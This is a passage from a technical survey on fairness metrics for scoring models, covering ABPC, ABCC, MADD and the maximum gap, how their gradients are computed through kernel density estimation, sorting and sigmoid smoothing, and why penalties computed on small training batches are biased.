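Rescaling doesn't change ABPC because a function that stretches part of the scale also lowers the density there, and the two effects cancel. It doesn't change the maximum gap either, because an increasing function only shifts the threshold at which the gap occurs. ABCC does change, because rescaling alters the widths of the regions that make up its area. For example, squaring the eleven scores turns 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 into 0.16, 0.25 and 0.81. The maximum gap is still 0.8 and ABPC is still 2, but ABCC rises from 0.16 to 0.184.

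This weakness matters when ABCC is used as a training penalty. Suppose a model replaces every score S with 0.45 + 0.1 × S. All scores now lie between 0.45 and 0.55, and ABCC falls to a tenth of its previous value. If the bank moves its threshold to match, it still approves exactly the same people.

However, fidelity is a questionable goal. Han and colleagues want different values of a metric to represent different degrees of unfairness, but a metric that is unaffected by rescaling cannot measure how far apart scores are. An increasing function can turn scores of 0.49 and 0.51 into 0.01 and 0.99, so the metric must have the same value for both pairs. De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-centric fairness*, prefer ABCC for this reason. Suppose the groups differ only in that a tenth of group 0 scores 0.85 while a tenth of group 1 scores 0.90. ABPC is 0.2, and it would still be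 0.2 if the lower score were 0.75. ABCC would rise from 0.005 to 0.015 because the groups' approval rates would differ over a wider range of thresholds.

The same limit applies to MADD once the two groups' scores fall in separate bins. With ten bins, MADD is 2 if every student in one group scores 0.45 and every student in the other scores 0.55, and it is still 2 if the scores are 0.05 and 0.95. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (2025) nevertheless describes MADD as capturing the severity of discrimination.

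In Han and colleagues' own results on Adult, ABPC was higher on average for a model with almost no rate gap between men and women than for one with a large rate gap. The first model used adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict each person's group from the score and the model is trained to prevent this. It had a rate gap of 0.3 percentage points and a mean gap of 0.6. The second model, trained with a mean-gap penalty, had a rate gap of 15.6 points. Average ABPC was 0.88 for the adversarial model and 0.81 for the other, though the adversarial model's ABPC varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.43. The adversarial model's accuracy was 76%, about what one would get by predicting a low income for everybody. It had probably given nearly everyone the same score, in which case tiny differences between the groups would be enough to produce a large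 ABPC.

### Averages that hide a local gap

ABCC has another weakness, common to all averages. In *On the Maximal Local Disparity of Fairness-Aware Classifiers*, Jin, Li and Feng (2024) compare two models trained on Adult, one with the existing method FairMixup and one with their own method.

| Model | ABCC | Maximum gap |
|---|---|---|
| FairMixup | 0.0659 | 0.2399 |
| Jin and colleagues' method | 0.0724 | 0.1362 |

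The FairMixup model is slightly fairer by ABCC, but at its worst threshold it gives one group positive decisions 24 percentage points more often than the other, compared with 14 points for the second model. Which model is preferable depends on what the user knows about the threshold. ABCC suits a user whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is rare. A model that predicts an uncommon event such as fraud may give nearly everyone a score below 0.1. ABCC then cannot be much above 0.1, however differently the model treats the groups, while the maximum gap can still be as high as 1.

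The maximum gap can mislead in its turn, because it may come from a very narrow range of scores. On the Bank Marketing data, Jin and colleagues found a maximum gap of 0.118 caused by a large number of clients with scores near 0.02. They therefore define a smoothed version:

MCDP(ε) = the largest value, over all points y, of the smallest rate gap between y − ε and y + ε

A gap now counts in full only if it persists over a stretch of thresholds 2ε wide, or at least ε wide at the ends of the scale. With ε = 0, the definition gives the maximum gap. Raising ε can lower the value but never increase it. In the eleven-person example, the gap of 0.8 covers thresholds from 0.4 to 0.5. MCDP(0.04) is still 0.8, because a stretch of 0.08 fits inside that range. MCDP(0.1) is 0.2, and MCDP(0.25) is zero.

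The last value shows that MCDP(ε) does not meet the sufficiency criterion when ε is above zero, since the two groups' scores never coincide. Jin and colleagues do limit how much the smoothing can hide. If the rate gap never changes faster than L per unit of score, and L is at most 2, then

ABCC ≤ MCDP(ε) + εL/2

With L = 2 and ε = 0.05, for instance, ABCC can exceed MCDP(ε) by at most 0.05. The choice of ε also affects which method looks best. On Adult, several existing methods changed rank as ε went from 0.05 to 0.1, and Jin and colleagues recommend reporting results for more than one value of ε.

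### When to require parity at every threshold

Parity at every threshold is worth requiring when the threshold will change or nobody knows it yet. Han and colleagues give the example of college admissions, where the numbers of places and applicants vary each year. Budgets for fraud investigations and lending change too. A developer may also have to choose between models before anyone has set a threshold, and *Fair Tree Classifier using Strong Demographic Parity* (2021) argues that this choice should not depend on an arbitrary threshold. Parity at every threshold also gives some protection to a bank that never changes its threshold. *AdapFair* (2024) points out that many people may score close to the threshold, so a threshold that balances approval rates in one dataset may not do so in the next.

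The guarantee covers yes-or-no decisions. When a model picks the highest-scoring of three or more classes, *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) notes that matching the groups' score distributions for each class separately does not ensure equal decisions, because the choice depends on all the class scores together.

If a bank always uses the same threshold, the gap in approval rates at that threshold already covers every decision it makes. In the four-person example, a threshold of 0.5 gives both groups the same approval rate. A penalty on ABCC, ABPC or the maximum gap would still shift the model's scores, which would lose some accuracy without benefiting any applicant.

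Parity at every threshold also conflicts with calibration, the property that 70% of people with a score of 0.7 repay. A calibrated model's average score for a group equals the group's repayment rate. If 80% of one group and 60% of the other repay, the averages must differ, but identical score distributions would make them equal. A calibrated model might still satisfy parity at a single threshold, for example by approving half of each group, even though the averages differ.

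De Vos and colleagues propose a compromise for organisations that know roughly where their thresholds will fall. A telephone company that offers discounts to customers who are likely to leave, for example, acts only on high scores. They call ABPC and ABCC "too rigid" for such cases and count only the part of the scale above the lowest threshold in use, τ:

ABCC_τ = ∫ from τ to 1 of |F₀(x) − F₁(x)| dx

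ABPC_τ likewise counts only the area between the density curves above τ. To test the idea, neural networks were trained on Adult and two customer datasets with a penalty on the Wasserstein distance between the groups' scores, using either all scores or only the top scores in each group. The restricted penalty gave a better balance between fairness and predictive performance, which is partly to be expected because both were measured only above τ. In one of the customer datasets, bias was artificially added to the labels. The two penalties performed about equally well when this bias was small, and the restricted penalty's advantage grew with the bias and with τ.

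A metric restricted to scores above a threshold can also be minimised by pushing every score below it. This happened when De Vos and colleagues tried a histogram-based penalty that applied only above τ, even with a very small penalty weight. Nobody then received a positive decision, leaving no gap to penalise. They avoided this by defining the region as a fixed percentage of each group, which can never be empty.

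## How is a metric built on estimated densities differentiated?

A penalty calculated from scores affects the model's parameters in two stages. A small change in a parameter θ changes the scores, and the new scores change the penalty M. The chain rule multiplies the two effects and adds them up over people:

dM/dθ = Σ (∂M/∂Sᵢ) × (dSᵢ/dθ)

Training software calculates the second factor automatically for any ordinary network. The first factor, the rate at which M changes with one person's score, depends on the metric and on how a program estimates it from a sample. Two programs can get nearly the same value for the same metric on the same data even though only one produces a gradient.

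### From scores to an estimated approval rate

Kernel density estimation (KDE) turns a set of scores into a smooth curve by placing a small bump on every score and averaging the bumps. For a group of n people,

f̂(x) = (1/(nh)) × Σ K((x − Sᵢ)/h)

K is the shape of the bump, usually the Gaussian bell curve K(u) = e^(−u²/2)/√(2π). The bandwidth h sets its width. With a Gaussian K and h = 0.1, about 95% of each bump's area lies within 0.2 of the score at its center.

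Cho, Hwang and Suh (2020), in *A Fair Classifier Using Kernel Density Estimation*, used this curve to make the rate gap differentiable. They estimate a group's approval rate as the area under its density curve above the threshold t:

estimated approval rate = ∫ from t to ∞ of f̂(x) dx = (1/n) × Σ Φ((Sᵢ − t)/h)

Here Φ(u) is the area under the bell curve to the left of u, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at u = 0. The slope of Φ is K, so the rate changes with one person's score by

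∂(estimated rate)/∂Sᵢ = (1/(nh)) × K((Sᵢ − t)/h)

Raising anybody's score raises the estimated rate, and the effect is largest for people at the threshold.

The penalty adds up the absolute differences between each group's rate and the overall rate. With two groups, this sum is exactly the rate gap. The absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, which Cho and colleagues round off with the Huber function:

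H(x) = x²/2 if |x| ≤ δ, and δ × (|x| − δ/2) otherwise

One experiment on synthetic data used δ = 1. Since rates cannot differ by more than 1, only the first part of the function ever applies, and the penalty is half the squared difference. For two groups of equal size, the penalty is a quarter of the squared rate gap, and its slope is half the gap. The slope is 0.2 when the gap is 0.4 and 0.02 when the gap is 0.04, whereas the absolute value would have a slope of 1 in both cases. With a fixed penalty weight, the squared form therefore tends to leave a small gap, because its slope shrinks along with the gap.

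The same formula covers equalized odds if the program estimates a separate rate for each combination of group and true label. Cho and colleagues also extend it to models that choose among several classes, by counting the area above 0.5 for each class. Such a model always chooses a class that scores above 0.5, but with three classes it may choose one that scores only 0.4, and the estimate largely misses these decisions. *Equal Experience in Recommender Systems* (2022) applies the technique to recommender systems.

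### Why this is still a surrogate

Integrating a Gaussian density estimate above the threshold t is the same as replacing each yes-or-no decision with a smooth step of width h. The estimated approval rate is therefore an average of Φ((S − t)/h), while the true rate is an average of the decisions themselves. Cho and colleagues present their method as computing the fairness measure directly, without a proxy such as the covariance between group and prediction, but it computes a smoothed version of the measure.

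This step is almost the same as the general sigmoid. Φ(u) differs from σ(1.7u) by less than 0.01 everywhere, so a bandwidth of h corresponds to a sigmoid with w ≈ 1.7/h, applied to the score minus the threshold. A bandwidth of 0.1 corresponds to w = 17, and the scale of 50 that Khatti and colleagues used corresponds to a bandwidth of 0.034. A NeurIPS reviewer of *A Fair Classifier Using Kernel Density Estimation* (2020) accordingly described the method as giving "(approximations to) fairness metrics". The method improves on the covariance because a narrower bandwidth brings the estimate closer to the true rate gap, which no setting of the covariance can do.

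The method also has a surrogate gap. In the earlier example with eleven people, group 0 has four scores of 0.4 and one of 0.9, and group 1 has six scores of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.45, the true gap in rates is 0.8.

| Bandwidth h | Estimated rate gap | Slope of group 0's rate for each score of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| 0.005 | 0.80 | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |

With h = 0.1, the bandwidth used in the synthetic experiment, the estimate is less than a third of the true gap. With h = 0.005, the estimate is correct but the gradient vanishes. Choosing h therefore involves the same compromise between accuracy and a usable gradient as choosing w for a sigmoid.

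To save computation, Cho and colleagues also approximate the tail area of the bell curve with a simple exponential formula, which is inaccurate for people near the threshold. With their constants, the formula gives 0.30 at the threshold, where the exact value is 0.5. Current software can calculate Φ directly.

### How much the bandwidth matters

Cho and colleagues argue that a rough choice of the bandwidth h is good enough for estimating an approval rate. They drew 10,000 values from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and estimated the share above 0.5. The true share is one half. Bandwidths of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 gave estimates of 0.506, 0.508 and 0.509, although the three density curves looked very different.

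This test was almost certain to pass because the distribution is symmetric around the threshold, so smoothing moves equal amounts of probability across it in each direction at any bandwidth. The eleven scores are not symmetric around 0.45, and their estimated gap falls from 0.79 to 0.24 when h rises from 0.02 to 0.1. Another NeurIPS reviewer noted that the paper did not evaluate how accurate the estimated rate was.

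Training needs the gradient of the rate as well as its value. If all the scores in a group rise by the same small amount, the estimated rate rises in proportion to f̂(t), the estimated density at the threshold. Cho and colleagues found that the estimated density is sensitive to h. With h = 0.001, only about 16 of their 10,000 values lie within two bandwidths of the threshold, and these supply nearly all of the gradient.

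Other kernel penalties can be less sensitive to bandwidth. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) uses Gaussian kernels to measure how far predictions depend on group membership. When the paper varied most of the bandwidths together from 0.5 to 20 on Adult, results were stable over a moderate range, but kernels with a bandwidth of 1 or less were "extremely peaked". Its main experiments use 10. These values do not carry over to a density of scores, because all scores lie between 0 and 1 and even a bandwidth of 1 would blur any two groups into nearly the same curve.

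### The gradient of ABPC

ABPC is the area between the two groups' density curves, and Han and colleagues estimate both curves with KDE. Suppose that the score Sᵢ of one member of group 0 rises slightly. Only that person's bump moves. Its height at a point x is

kᵢ(x) = (1/h) × K((x − Sᵢ)/h)

A bump that moves to the right becomes lower on its left side and higher on its right side. Group 0's curve therefore changes at the rate −kᵢ′(x)/n₀, where n₀ is the size of the group, and

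∂ABPC/∂Sᵢ = −(1/n₀) × ∫₀¹ s(x) kᵢ′(x) dx

The sign s(x) is +1 where group 0's curve is higher and −1 where group 1's curve is higher, so it changes only where the curves cross. The crossing points move slightly, but this doesn't affect the derivative because the distance between the curves is zero there.

Between two crossings, s(x) is constant, and the integral of kᵢ′ is simply the bump's height at one end minus its height at the other. Adding up the stretches, which amounts to integration by parts, gives

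∂ABPC/∂Sᵢ = (1/n₀) × [ Σ Δⱼ kᵢ(cⱼ) + s(0) kᵢ(0) − s(1) kᵢ(1) ]

The cⱼ are the points where the two groups' curves cross. Δⱼ is +2 if group 0's curve rises above group 1's at cⱼ, moving from left to right, and −2 if it falls below. For a member of group 1, the expression changes sign and n₁ replaces n₀.

The gradient thus depends only on the height of a person's bump at the crossings and at the two ends of the scale. A Gaussian bump falls to about 1/90 of its peak height three bandwidths from its centre, and to less than 1/250,000 at five. Scores far from a crossing get almost no gradient, even if they contribute a lot to the difference between the groups.

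In the eleven-person example, the curves cross at about 0.449 and 0.702 with h = 0.02, and at about 0.428 and 0.739 with h = 0.1. The last column of the table leaves out the two end terms, which is the same as measuring the area over the whole number line instead of from 0 to 1.

| | h = 0.02 | h = 0.1 | h = 0.1, no end terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated ABPC | 1.98 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Gradient for each score of 0.4 (group 0) | −0.39 | −1.53 | −1.53 |
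| Gradient for the score of 0.9 (group 0) | −0.00001 | −0.05 | +0.44 |
| Gradient for each score of 0.5 (group 1) | +0.26 | +0.95 | +0.95 |

Gradient descent moves each score against its gradient, so it raises the scores of 0.4 and lowers those of 0.5, which brings the two clusters together. The score of 0.9 has practically no gradient, because with h = 0.02 the nearest crossing is ten bandwidths away, even though this score accounts for the whole rate gap at thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9.

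A wider bandwidth reaches more people but measures something else. With h = 0.1, the estimate is 0.84, while the true ABPC is 2.

The problem is worst when the groups are furthest apart. If everyone in group 0 scores 0.1 and everyone in group 1 scores 0.9, the curves cross at 0.5, which is four bandwidths from every score even with h = 0.1. ABPC is then close to its maximum of 2 and almost flat. This follows from fidelity, since a metric unaffected by rescaling cannot measure how far apart the groups are.

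The model's output layer weakens the gradient further. If S = σ(d), the score changes with the raw output d at the rate S × (1 − S), which is 0.25 for a score of 0.5, 0.09 for a score of 0.9 and 0.01 for a score of 0.99.

### Errors at the ends of the scale

The end terms can reverse the direction in which training moves a score. When h = 0.1, the gradient for the score of 0.9 is +0.44 without the end terms, so gradient descent lowers the score towards the other group. With them, the gradient is −0.05, so gradient descent raises the score towards 1.

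This happens because part of each bump lies outside the range from 0 to 1. Han and colleagues' formula counts only the area inside the range, so moving a bump over the edge reduces the measured ABPC without making the groups more alike. In the example with scores of 0.1 and 0.9, the end terms are much larger than the crossing term, so the penalty would push group 0's scores towards 0 and group 1's towards 1, away from each other.

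A standard correction for this boundary bias is to reflect the part of each bump that falls outside the range back inside it, which makes the end terms cancel. Another solution is to estimate the densities of the raw outputs d, which have no upper or lower limit. This works for ABPC because an invertible rescaling does not change its true value, but the bandwidth then has to suit the scale of d.

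Han and colleagues calculate the area by evaluating both curves at M evenly spaced points. This gives nearly the same gradient as the exact integral if the points are closer together than the bandwidth, because the height of a smooth curve at a fixed point changes smoothly with the scores.

### Two ways to calculate ABCC

Two papers appear to disagree about whether ABCC, the area between the cumulative curves, can be differentiated. Han and colleagues state that it is differentiable and can be optimised directly. Jin and colleagues write that the empirical distribution functions, the cumulative curves computed from a sample, are not differentiable with respect to the model's parameters. Both can be right, depending on how a program calculates the area.

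The empirical curve for group 0 is a staircase that rises by 1/n₀ at each person's score. Its height at a fixed point x is the number of people who score x or less, divided by n₀. As Jin and colleagues point out, its slope is therefore zero, for the same reason that an approval rate's is.

The area between two staircases is another matter, because moving a score moves the edge of a step and makes some rectangle wider or narrower. If both groups have n members, sorting the scores gives the area exactly:

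ABCC = (1/n) × Σ | S₀₍ᵢ₎ − S₁₍ᵢ₎ |

S₀₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest score in group 0, and S₁₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest in group 1. As long as the order of the scores stays the same, empirical ABCC is linear in the scores. Its slope with respect to a person's score is 1/n if that score is above the score of the same rank in the other group, and −1/n if it is below. Empirical ABCC is therefore piecewise linear and differentiable almost everywhere without smoothing.

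*Convergence of empirical subgradients for optimal transport-based objectives* (Le, 2026) gives a version for groups of different sizes. It cuts the range of ranks from 0 to 1 at every multiple of 1/n₀ or 1/n₁. Each piece pairs one member of group 0 with one member of group 1, and ABCC is the sum of the distances between paired members, each weighted by the length of its piece. For example, groups of five and six people produce ten pieces.

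In the eleven-person example, the slope is −0.2 for each score of 0.4 and +0.2 for the score of 0.9. Gradient descent therefore lowers the high score as strongly as it raises each low one, however far away the high score is. The mean gap is already zero in this example, so a penalty on it would not change any score.

A program can easily lose this gradient. Han and colleagues describe estimating ABCC by averaging the differences between the staircases at M fixed points. With 100 points spaced 0.01 apart, moving a score from 0.403 to 0.407 crosses no point, so the estimate doesn't change. Each of the 100 differences has a slope of zero, and so does their average. A finer grid brings the estimate closer to the exact area, but the slope remains zero for any number of points.

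Han and colleagues base their argument for differentiability on KDE, but they measure ABCC with staircase-shaped cumulative curves. Integrating the estimated densities instead gives smooth cumulative curves. A fixed grid then works, and the bandwidth matters much less than it does for ABPC. With h = 0.1, the slope is −0.18 for each score of 0.4 and +0.17 for the score of 0.9, compared with the exact −0.2 and +0.2. Sorting is simpler and has no bandwidth to set. Jin and colleagues trained their own ABCC penalty for comparison, and it has a smoothing setting that the sorted formula would have made unnecessary.

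### The maximum gap and MADD

Sorting does not give the maximum gap a useful gradient, because the gap's empirical value depends only on the order in which members of the two groups appear along the scale. In the eleven-person example, the gap stays at 0.8 if the scores of 0.4 move to 0.3 or to 0.49. The slope is zero until one person's score passes another's, and then the value may jump.

Jin and colleagues replace each step of the staircases with a sigmoid:

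smoothed gap at x = | average of σ(w(x − Sᵢ)) in group 0 − average of σ(w(x − Sᵢ)) in group 1 |

They call w the temperature and prove that the smoothed gap approaches the empirical gap as w grows, at every x that is not one of the scores. The formula is also a form of kernel density estimation, with logistic bumps of width 1/w instead of Gaussian ones.

For each batch, the program first finds the point x* where the smoothed gap is largest. It then treats x* as fixed and lowers the gap there, together with the prediction loss. Holding x* fixed does not distort the gradient, because the smoothed gap is flat at its peak, so a small shift in x* barely changes it. But only scores near x* receive much gradient, and if two distant thresholds have similar gaps, x* may jump back and forth between them during training.

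Smoothing lowers the value here too. For the eleven scores, the largest smoothed gap is 0.32 with w = 20 and 0.66 with w = 50, while the true maximum gap is 0.8. Jin and colleagues tried temperatures of 5, 10, 20 and 50 on tabular and image data, and found that 10 and 20 gave the best balance between accuracy and fairness. They attribute this to the same compromise between a close approximation and a usable gradient. Khatti and colleagues had good results with a scale of 50 under a different training procedure, so probably no single value is best.

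MADD, the histogram version of ABPC, has the same defect as the maximum gap. It counts the people in each bin, and the counts change only when a score crosses the edge of a bin. With ten bins, a score can move from 0.41 to 0.49 with no effect. A smooth version could let each person belong partly to neighbouring bins, using the difference of two sigmoids for a bin that runs from a to b:

share of a person in the bin = σ(w(S − a)) − σ(w(S − b))

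The shares need a correction at 0 and 1, where part of the membership would otherwise fall outside the scale. By this point, the method differs little from ABPC with KDE.

### Kinks and subgradients

Even the usable penalties have kinks, points where the slope changes abruptly. The absolute value |x| has a slope of −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right. At zero it has no single slope, but any number from −1 to +1 is a subgradient, which an optimiser can use in place of the gradient. Software usually uses 0.

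ABCC has a kink wherever two partners have equal scores or two members of a group are tied. In the example, the six scores of 0.5 are tied. If one of them rises alone, that person becomes the top-ranked member of group 1 and their score moves closer to the score of 0.9, so ABCC falls. ABCC also falls if one of them drops alone, because it moves closer to the scores of 0.4.

A program that sorts the scores puts the tied ones in an arbitrary order. Four of the six applicants get a slope of +1/6, one gets +0.1 and the other gets −1/6. These slopes add up to 0.6, the rate at which ABCC rises if all six scores rise together. If the six applicants have identical features, their scores can only move together, so the arbitrary order does no harm.

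Exact ties are rare when a network produces continuous scores, so a kink seldom matters at any one step. The kink at perfect parity matters more, because it is the point that training is meant to approach. A person's slope under ABCC is the same whether their partner is 0.3 or 0.0003 away. Near parity, the sign can flip from one step to the next, and the scores may keep jumping past each other unless the learning rate falls. Squaring the distances avoids this:

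squared penalty = (1/(2n)) × Σ (S₀₍ᵢ₎ − S₁₍ᵢ₎)²

This is half the squared Wasserstein-2 distance. Like ABCC, it is zero only if the two groups have the same scores, but its slopes are proportional to the distances between partners. In the eleven-person example, using the version for unequal groups, each score of 0.4 has a slope of −0.02, while the score of 0.9, which is furthest from the other group, has a slope of +0.08 and so moves fastest.

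### Whether gradients from samples approach the true gradient

As the sample grows, a metric estimated from it may approach its true value even though its gradient does not approach the true gradient. Le studied this problem for penalties based on optimal transport, a family of distances that includes ABCC and the squared penalty.

For the squared penalty, with probability one, every subgradient computed from the sample is close to a true subgradient at the same or a nearby setting of the parameters once both groups are large enough. This also holds for the whole training objective, including the prediction loss, so a point where training on the sample can settle is close to a point where training on the full population could settle. The resulting model may still be poor, since training a network may settle well short of the best solution.

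The theorem requires scores that change smoothly with the parameters and a smooth measure of the distance between partners. It does not cover ABCC, whose absolute distance has a kink, or networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, x). Han and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both used ReLU units in their networks for tabular data.

Le gives simple examples of what can go wrong when both kinks occur together. One example starts with two samples from the same uniform distribution and adds max(0, θ) to every value in the first. The true distance between the distributions is then max(0, θ), which has a slope of 1 just to the right of zero. In the samples, the slope there is the average of n signs, each +1 or −1 depending on which sample has the larger value at that rank. Neighbouring ranks tend to have the same sign, so the average does not converge to a single value as n grows. In the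 limit, it is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1.

In a second example, three quarters of the values behave this way, and the rest add a steady upward slope. The true objective rises on both sides of zero. But in about a third of large samples, the sample objective falls just to the right of zero and then rises again, which creates a false minimum where training could stop. Le plotted such cases with samples of 10,000. Over 1,000 repetitions, the slope to the right of zero ranged from about −0.5 to 1, while the true slope is 1.

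ABCC may still work as a penalty in practice, because these examples need a kink in the model at exactly the point where the compared distributions coincide, and the false slopes appear only for shifts smaller than the sampling noise. With a smooth model, the first example would cause no conflict, because the true distance would be |θ| and any slope between −1 and 1 would be a valid subgradient at zero. The examples do give a reason to prefer the squared penalty when a model is already close to parity. The favourable theorem applies to samples that keep growing, but each training step uses a batch of fixed size.

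### Which estimators give a gradient

| Metric | Estimator | Useful gradient? | What must be smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | group averages | yes, for everyone | nothing |
| Rate gap | count above the threshold | no | the decision |
| Rate gap | KDE, as in Cho and colleagues | yes, near the threshold | the decision, through h |
| ABPC | KDE | yes, near crossings | the densities, with a correction at 0 and 1 |
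| MADD | histogram | no | membership of bins |
| ABCC | sorted scores | yes, for nearly everyone | nothing |
| ABCC | staircases on a fixed grid | no | the steps |
| Squared Wasserstein-2 distance | sorted scores | yes, larger for distant scores | nothing |
| Maximum gap | staircases | no | the steps |
| Maximum gap | sigmoids, as in Jin and colleagues | yes, near the worst threshold | the steps, through w |

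## How far can a penalty computed on a small batch be trusted?

Each training step calculates the penalty from a batch, often of about a hundred people, of whom only a dozen may belong to a minority group. Two samples from the same distribution almost never match exactly, so the distance between them is above zero even when a model treats both groups alike. Averaging over many batches doesn't remove this error, because distances are never negative and so can't cancel each other out.

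### Unfairness that comes from sampling

Suppose a model is perfectly fair and spreads the scores of both groups evenly between 0 and 1. A batch of 128 people with a 10% minority contains about 13 people from one group and 115 from the other. The share of a group that scores x or less varies from batch to batch, and the difference between the two groups' shares has an average of zero and a variance of

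x(1 − x) × (1/13 + 1/115)

ABCC, the area between the two cumulative curves, adds up the absolute value of this difference. Under the normal approximation, the average absolute value of a quantity centered on zero is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Therefore

expected ABCC ≈ √(2/π) × √(1/13 + 1/115) × ∫₀¹ √(x(1 − x)) dx

= 0.798 × 0.293 × 0.393 ≈ 0.09

The true value is zero. For comparison, Han and colleagues report an ABCC of 0.075 between racial groups and 0.080 between men and women for a model with no bias correction on ACS-Income. A fair model can therefore look as unfair in a batch of this size as a real, uncorrected model.

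The same formula gives the error for other batches.

| People in the batch | Minority | Majority | Expected ABCC of a fair model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 13 | 115 | 0.092 |
| 128, equal groups | 64 | 64 | 0.055 |
| 512 | 51 | 461 | 0.046 |
| 2,048 | 205 | 1,843 | 0.023 |

The smaller group causes most of the error. Quadrupling the batch size halves the error, and reducing it to 0.01 would take a batch of about 11,000 people.

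The error matters less when the groups really differ. At a threshold of 0.5, in a batch with 13 people from one group and 115 from the other, the measured rate gap averages about 0.12 if the true gap is zero, 0.14 if it is 0.1, and 0.30 if it is 0.3. A batch penalty is therefore most misleading close to parity, where training is supposed to end up.

This error affects the gradient, as a constant error would not, because it depends on how widely the scores are spread. If the fair model compressed its scores into a range half as wide, its expected ABCC would fall from 0.092 to 0.046. The penalty therefore rewards the model for giving everybody similar scores, even when there is no gap between groups.

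### Why densities are harder to estimate

Han and colleagues derive that, for a sample of N people, the mean squared error of the estimate is of order 1/N for ABCC and N^(−4/5) for ABPC, the area between the two density curves. Halving the typical error therefore requires 4 times as many people for ABCC and about 5.7 times as many for ABPC, while dividing it by ten requires 100 times and about 316 times as many, respectively.

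The difference arises because everyone in a group helps to estimate its cumulative curve at a point x, since each person scores either above or below x. Only people with scores near x help to estimate the density there. With a bandwidth of h, about nh of the n people in a group are close enough to count, so the variance of the estimate is of order 1/(nh). A wider bandwidth includes more people but blurs the curve, which adds a squared error of order h⁴ if the true density is smooth. The best compromise makes the two errors equal:

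h⁴ = 1/(nh), so h = n^(−1/5) and the squared error is of order n^(−4/5)

This rate does not hold at the ends of the scale unless the program corrects the boundary error described in the previous section.

Han and colleagues also checked the estimates on synthetic scores from known distributions. ABCC had the smallest relative error at every sample size. Mutual information, a measure of dependence that they calculated from estimated densities, had the largest.

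### Choosing the bandwidth

For histograms, Verger and colleagues worked out how the best bin width depends on the sizes of the two groups. They prove that the error of MADD, the histogram version of ABPC, is smallest when the bin width is of the order of

((√n₀ + √n₁) / √(n₀n₁))^(2/3)

For two groups of n people, the bin width h and the error both shrink as n^(−1/3). Histograms converge more slowly than kernel estimates because their flat bins blur the curve by an amount of order h instead of h².

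One simulation tested the theory with 10,000 scores per group, drawn from two known distributions. The formula gives a width of 0.074, but in the simulation MADD was closest to the true distance at widths between 0.007 and 0.040, and its error rose quickly at widths above 0.1. When the sample size was varied, with equal groups and a good width each time, the error was 0.08 with 403 people in total and 0.028 with 2,981.

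The true distance is unknown for real data, so they rely on their search for a range of stable values. They applied it to four types of model that predict whether students at the Open University, a British distance-learning university, will pass a course. In an earlier paper they had simply set the width to 0.01. For one of the courses, using the search instead left 7 of 12 MADD values unchanged and moved the other five by 0.026 on average. This is some reassurance about the old width, but a stable value can still be inaccurate. For example, nearest-neighbour models and decision trees output only a few distinct scores, which keeps MADD stable over a wide range of widths however few students there are.

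These bin widths do not work for small batches. For groups of 13 and 115, the formula gives a width of 0.52, which allows only one bin, and with one bin MADD is always zero. With narrower bins, MADD mostly measures noise. For the fair model with evenly spread scores, the expected MADD is about 0.7 with ten bins and 1.2 with 25. That 1.2 is as high as the MADD of 1.19 that Verger and colleagues found in their simulation, where the two distributions were very different.

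The code published by Han and colleagues computes ABPC with a bandwidth set separately for each group by Scott's rule, which multiplies the standard deviation of the group's scores by n^(−1/5), where n is the group's size. In the batch example, the minority would get a bandwidth of 0.17 and the majority 0.11, so the two curves would have different shapes even if the scores had the same distribution. This hardly matters when measuring thousands of people. A training penalty, however, should use the same bandwidth for both groups, and that bandwidth should be fixed, because one calculated from the batch changes whenever the scores do.

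### Why batch gradients are biased

The prediction loss avoids this problem because it is an average with one term per person. Its batch gradient is therefore unbiased, meaning that the average over all possible batches equals the gradient for the whole population. The gradient from one batch may point in a poor direction, but the errors cancel out over many steps.

A fairness penalty usually applies a nonlinear function, such as an absolute value or a square, to a difference between averages, so its average over small batches generally differs from its value on the full data. The simplest case is the mean gap. Suppose group 0's average score is truly 0.05 higher than group 1's. With evenly spread scores and groups of 13 and 115, the difference in a batch has a standard deviation of 0.084, so it has the wrong sign in about 28% of batches. In those batches, the penalty raises group 0's scores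 instead of lowering them. The slope of the absolute gap with respect to group 0's average score is −1 in those batches and 1 in the rest, so it averages about 0.45, while the true slope is 1. The penalty therefore has less than half of its intended strength, and it weakens further as the gap closes.

Squaring the gap produces a different error:

average of (batch gap)² = (true gap)² + variance of the batch gap

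Here the true squared gap is 0.0025 and the variance is 0.0071, so nearly three quarters of the average penalty is noise. The variance depends on how spread out the scores are within each group, and gradient descent lowers the variance along with the gap.

Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022) proved in *Metrizing Fairness* that the upward bias affects a whole family of distances called integral probability metrics. Each is the largest difference between the two groups' averages of ψ(S) that any function ψ in a chosen set can produce. If the set consists of all yes-or-no decisions at a threshold, the distance is the maximum gap. If it consists of all functions with a slope between −1 and 1, the distance is ABCC. In each batch, the program in effect picks the function that makes the groups in that batch look most different. Averaged over batches, the resulting maximum is at least as large as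 the true difference for any one function chosen in advance, so it is at least as large as the true distance. When the groups have identical distributions, it is strictly larger unless everybody has the same score.

Gradient descent with batches of a fixed size can converge, but it minimises the average batch penalty instead of the true one. *Dr. FERMI* (2023), which develops a penalty for data that may change after training, claims that training with ordinary batch gradients fails to converge for such an objective and may produce unfair models. The claim about convergence is too strong as a general rule.

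### Two distances with unbiased gradients

Rychener and colleagues found an exact correction for two distances. The squared L2 distance adds up the squared differences between the cumulative curves:

squared L2 = ∫ (F₀(x) − F₁(x))² dx

It resembles ABCC but gives more weight to large rate gaps. In the earlier example with eleven people, it is 0.8² × 0.1 + 0.2² × 0.4 = 0.08. It differs from the previous section's squared Wasserstein-2 distance, and the correction does not cover that distance.

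The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares people in pairs. A kernel K(s, s′) measures how similar two scores are, and

squared MMD = average K within group 0 + average K within group 1 − 2 × average K between the groups

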